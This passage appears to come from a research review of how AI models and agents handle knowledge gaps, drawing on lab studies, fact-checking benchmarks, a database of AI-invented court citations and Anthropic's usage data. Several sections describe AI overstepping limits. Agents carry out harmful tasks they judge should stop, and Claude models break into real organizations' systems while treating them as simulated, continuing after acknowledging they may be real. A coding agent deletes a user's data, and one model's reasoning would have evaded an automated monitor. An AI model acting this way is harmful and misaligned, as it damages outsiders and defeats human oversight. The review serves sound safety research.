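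In several experiments, agents judged actions better than they acted. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), ten combinations of model and harness assessed proposed actions well but often acted too early or investigated too little when they did the work themselves. In *SEAM*, agents that reasoned before acting carried out 18–51% of the harmful tasks. When asked separately, they answered "STOP" to 81–89% of the tasks they carried out. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in decisions about tools. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found one in older chat models, which often recognized an ambiguous question when asked about it but rarely requested clarification.

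Part of this difference may arise because asking whether a task is feasible draws attention to a problem the agent might not otherwise have considered. Chen and colleagues avoid this in their main test by checking whether the agent's own work shows that it recognized the problem, and they still find a gap.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) looked for another explanation in the activations of three kinds of model. The models sometimes judged that a policy forbade an action but still preferred to take it. Probes trained on activations during judgment could still detect the safety information while the model was choosing an action. But interventions that changed the judgment had only a weak effect on the choice. If the same is true when a model lacks information, training an agent to describe its doubts better may do little to change what it does.

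Results differ on which gaps are hardest for agents to notice. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, contradictions were the easiest gaps for Claude Opus 4.6 to find from the task description. In *From Evidence to Action*, agents reacted more to a conflicting claim from the person making the request than to missing evidence. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with 28% of pairs right, and missing tools were the easiest, with 67%. The results probably differ because of where the conflict appears. Incompatible sentences in a request are next to each other, but conflicting records may come from different tools several steps apart, and the agent has to compare them without being told to.

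## What deployed systems show

The experiments so far put models in situations that researchers had designed. Records of deployed products cover current models, real users' questions, and mistakes that lead to fines or lost data. But they rarely include interactions where nothing went wrong, and few people outside the developer can examine the model's internal state or rerun an interaction with one thing changed. When a lawyer files a brief citing a court case that a model invented, we learn that nobody stopped the error, but not whether the model had any signal that it was guessing.

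### The same questions every day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* puts the number of chatbots at five. They were probably Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the five in TRT Haber's Turkish news story from the same month, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. One answer a day would make 70 answers per question from each chatbot, or 7,700 in all.

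Two of the study's criteria concern knowledge gaps: whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty, and whether it recognizes that its knowledge may be out of date. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive topics. When the chatbots went wrong, they often left out a necessary warning. Some presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Despite the study's title, Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases". Marking answers this way can't measure calibration.

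An outdated benefit rate is a knowledge gap, but the mistake about the UK's nations is partly a task gap, because the person asking may not have mentioned living in Scotland. The chatbot would then have to ask where they live or explain how the rules differ between nations.

Daily repetition resembles the consistency checks described earlier, but a changed answer is harder to interpret because the search results, the model or the policy itself may have changed overnight. If a chatbot is right on 80% of days, independently from day to day, someone who asks once gets a wrong answer 20% of the time. Someone who asks on two days gets one right and one wrong answer 32% of the time, and two wrong answers 4% of the time. But if the error comes from an old web page that stays at the top of the search results for a week, asking again during that week will rarely expose it.

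A later correction doesn't show that a model detected its own error. In the first five months of an earlier trial, Full Fact found 39 major errors in models' answers about false claims circulating online. Some models corrected their answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. In those cases, the correction seems to have come from outside the model.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of chatbot answers about the news contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the researchers asked more than 3,100 questions, and many of the biased or inaccurate answers sounded misleadingly confident.

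These rates depend on how much a chatbot writes. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims contains an error 18% of the time and one with 25 claims 40% of the time. Still, Claude had the best sources in the test but over four times ChatGPT's error rate. In Şenol and colleagues' tests without tools, the Claude models were the most cautious. The two tests used different versions, but a model's caution when answering from memory may be a poor guide to its accuracy when summarizing what it has found.

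### Invented court cases

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps the largest public collection of such errors, a database of court decisions in cases where someone relied on material that AI had made up, usually a citation. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in late December 2025. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported 1,600, from 35 countries, in June 2026. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill. The database has grown by an average of about five entries a day since December, though some may be older decisions that contributors found late.

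Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford notes that, besides invented cases, the database covers false quotations from real cases, misrepresentations of them, and reliance on cases that courts have since overturned. The last kind of error may have the same cause as the outdated policies that Full Fact described. In both, the model may have learned something that was true at the time but has since changed.

The entries in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* contain more information about why people filed the errors than about why models made them. According to the entry on *Garner v. Kadince*, an unlicensed law clerk had queried ChatGPT, and the lawyers filed the petition without reviewing it. One case cited in the petition was not in any official database, so a single lookup would have exposed the error. In another entry, a lawyer admitted using AI to draft a motion without checking the citations,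 and the court imposed a $2,500 penalty.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When their opponents and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had generated those too. More text from the same model couldn't confirm that the cases existed, because the model could invent opinions as well as case names.

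The database can't give an error rate. As a simplification, the number of decisions in it is

N × f × u × d

where N is the number of citations that AI writes for people preparing court documents, f is the share it invents, u is the share of those that someone files unchecked, and d is the share of those that lead to a recorded decision. With u = 20% and d = 10%, a million citations of which 10% are invented would produce 2,000 decisions. So would ten million citations of which 1% are invented. The count could therefore keep rising while models improved, simply because more people used them.

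beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes Charlotin's own warning that the database doesn't track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. It also misses every warning that worked. If a chatbot tells a lawyer that it can't confirm a case exists, and the lawyer removes the citation, no judge ever writes about it. Even for the failures, the main table lists the tool, the kind of error and the penalty, but not whether the chatbot expressed any doubt.

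Researchers can measure how often a system hallucinates if they choose the questions themselves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools that retrieve documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. So being able to look up documents hasn't been enough to prevent these errors.

### A false premise that models kept

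A developer can learn more from an incident because it has the full record and can rerun the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines security exercises in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The incidents occurred during testing, not customer use. Unlike Gemini's belief about TEA, the false premise came from the instructions, and the models received plenty of evidence against it.

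In the run that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. It attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72% of steps and ignored the question in the rest. Anthropic then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model. These copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, so the model could recognize the evidence.

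That comparison exaggerates the failure somewhat. The copies saw the evidence without the earlier context and answered a direct question, whereas the 1% figure includes only what the model volunteered. The model also had reason to give the instructions some weight. But Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of answers soon after it committed to a harmful plan, but in almost none by the time it carried the plan out, even though the evidence had been accumulating.

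Better monitoring might not have been enough. At one point, adding stronger evidence raised the share of replies in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often. It abandoned its original route only when told outright in a message that the machine was on the public internet. Agents in the laboratory also noticed blockers without acting on them, but here the model's actions affected outsiders.

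The other models failed differently. An internal research model did test whether the internet was real, but decided it was a full replica. It later realized its mistake and stopped, though in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to a simulation. By September it had concluded that it shouldn't have relied on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. The same caution applies to the explanation the coding agent gave PocketOS's founder after deleting his data. Anthropic also found that an automated monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the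 surroundings were simulated. A second model asked to check a premise should therefore see the evidence without the first model's argument.

Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity. This result doesn't show how often models fail to revise false premises, because most of those records presumably contained no false premise of this kind.

### How often agents stop to ask

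Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 500,000 interactive sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, using Claude to classify what happened. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to figures quoted by the software company Cosmic.

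Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may ask unnecessarily or at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it asks. The data also don't show how often it should have asked. For example, if Claude asked in 8% of turns on simple tasks and 16% on complex ones, but needed to ask in 10% and 40%, it would have caught at most 80% of the gaps on simple tasks and 40% on complex ones. Trinh and colleagues could measure the share of gaps their agents found because they had planted the gaps.

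The reasons for stopping are more informative:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

These five are mostly gaps in information about the task and choices that belong to the user, and none is doubt about something the model had learned. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Some of those interruptions must have been for gaps the agent hadn't noticed, and there were presumably other gaps that neither the agent nor the user noticed.

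In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, about 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. The published figures don't show whether the agents checked or asked before taking these actions.

A person watching an agent may get only occasional chances to correct it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which each prompt led to around ten actions on average. After adjusting for the kind of task, 15% of expert-led sessions that ran into trouble ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novice-led ones. Experts may catch errors that the agent misses, but they may also give better instructions. The study excludes sessions that run without a person, where the agent has nobody to ask.

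### What recurs and what stays hidden

Two laboratory findings also appear in deployed systems. Models give false or outdated answers without warning, and an agent can acknowledge a problem and continue anyway. There is much less evidence for the second finding, because it requires a record of what the agent wrote before it acted, and companies rarely publish those records.

Records from deployed systems contain almost no cases where a model needlessly said "I don't know", because the customer usually just looks elsewhere. Public collections of errors therefore make a model that answers everything look worse than one that declines too often, even if the second is less useful.

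Incoherent knowledge is also hard to recognize from a single mistake. In the leap-year example, the record would contain only a wrong date. Similarly, no one can tell from one invented citation whether repeated sampling would have caught it.

A company that runs agents could estimate how many errors they miss by checking a random sample of the actions that raised no warning. If 1% of those actions rest on a false premise, 1,000 checks would find about ten. The company can't get this estimate from complaints, court decisions or accidents.
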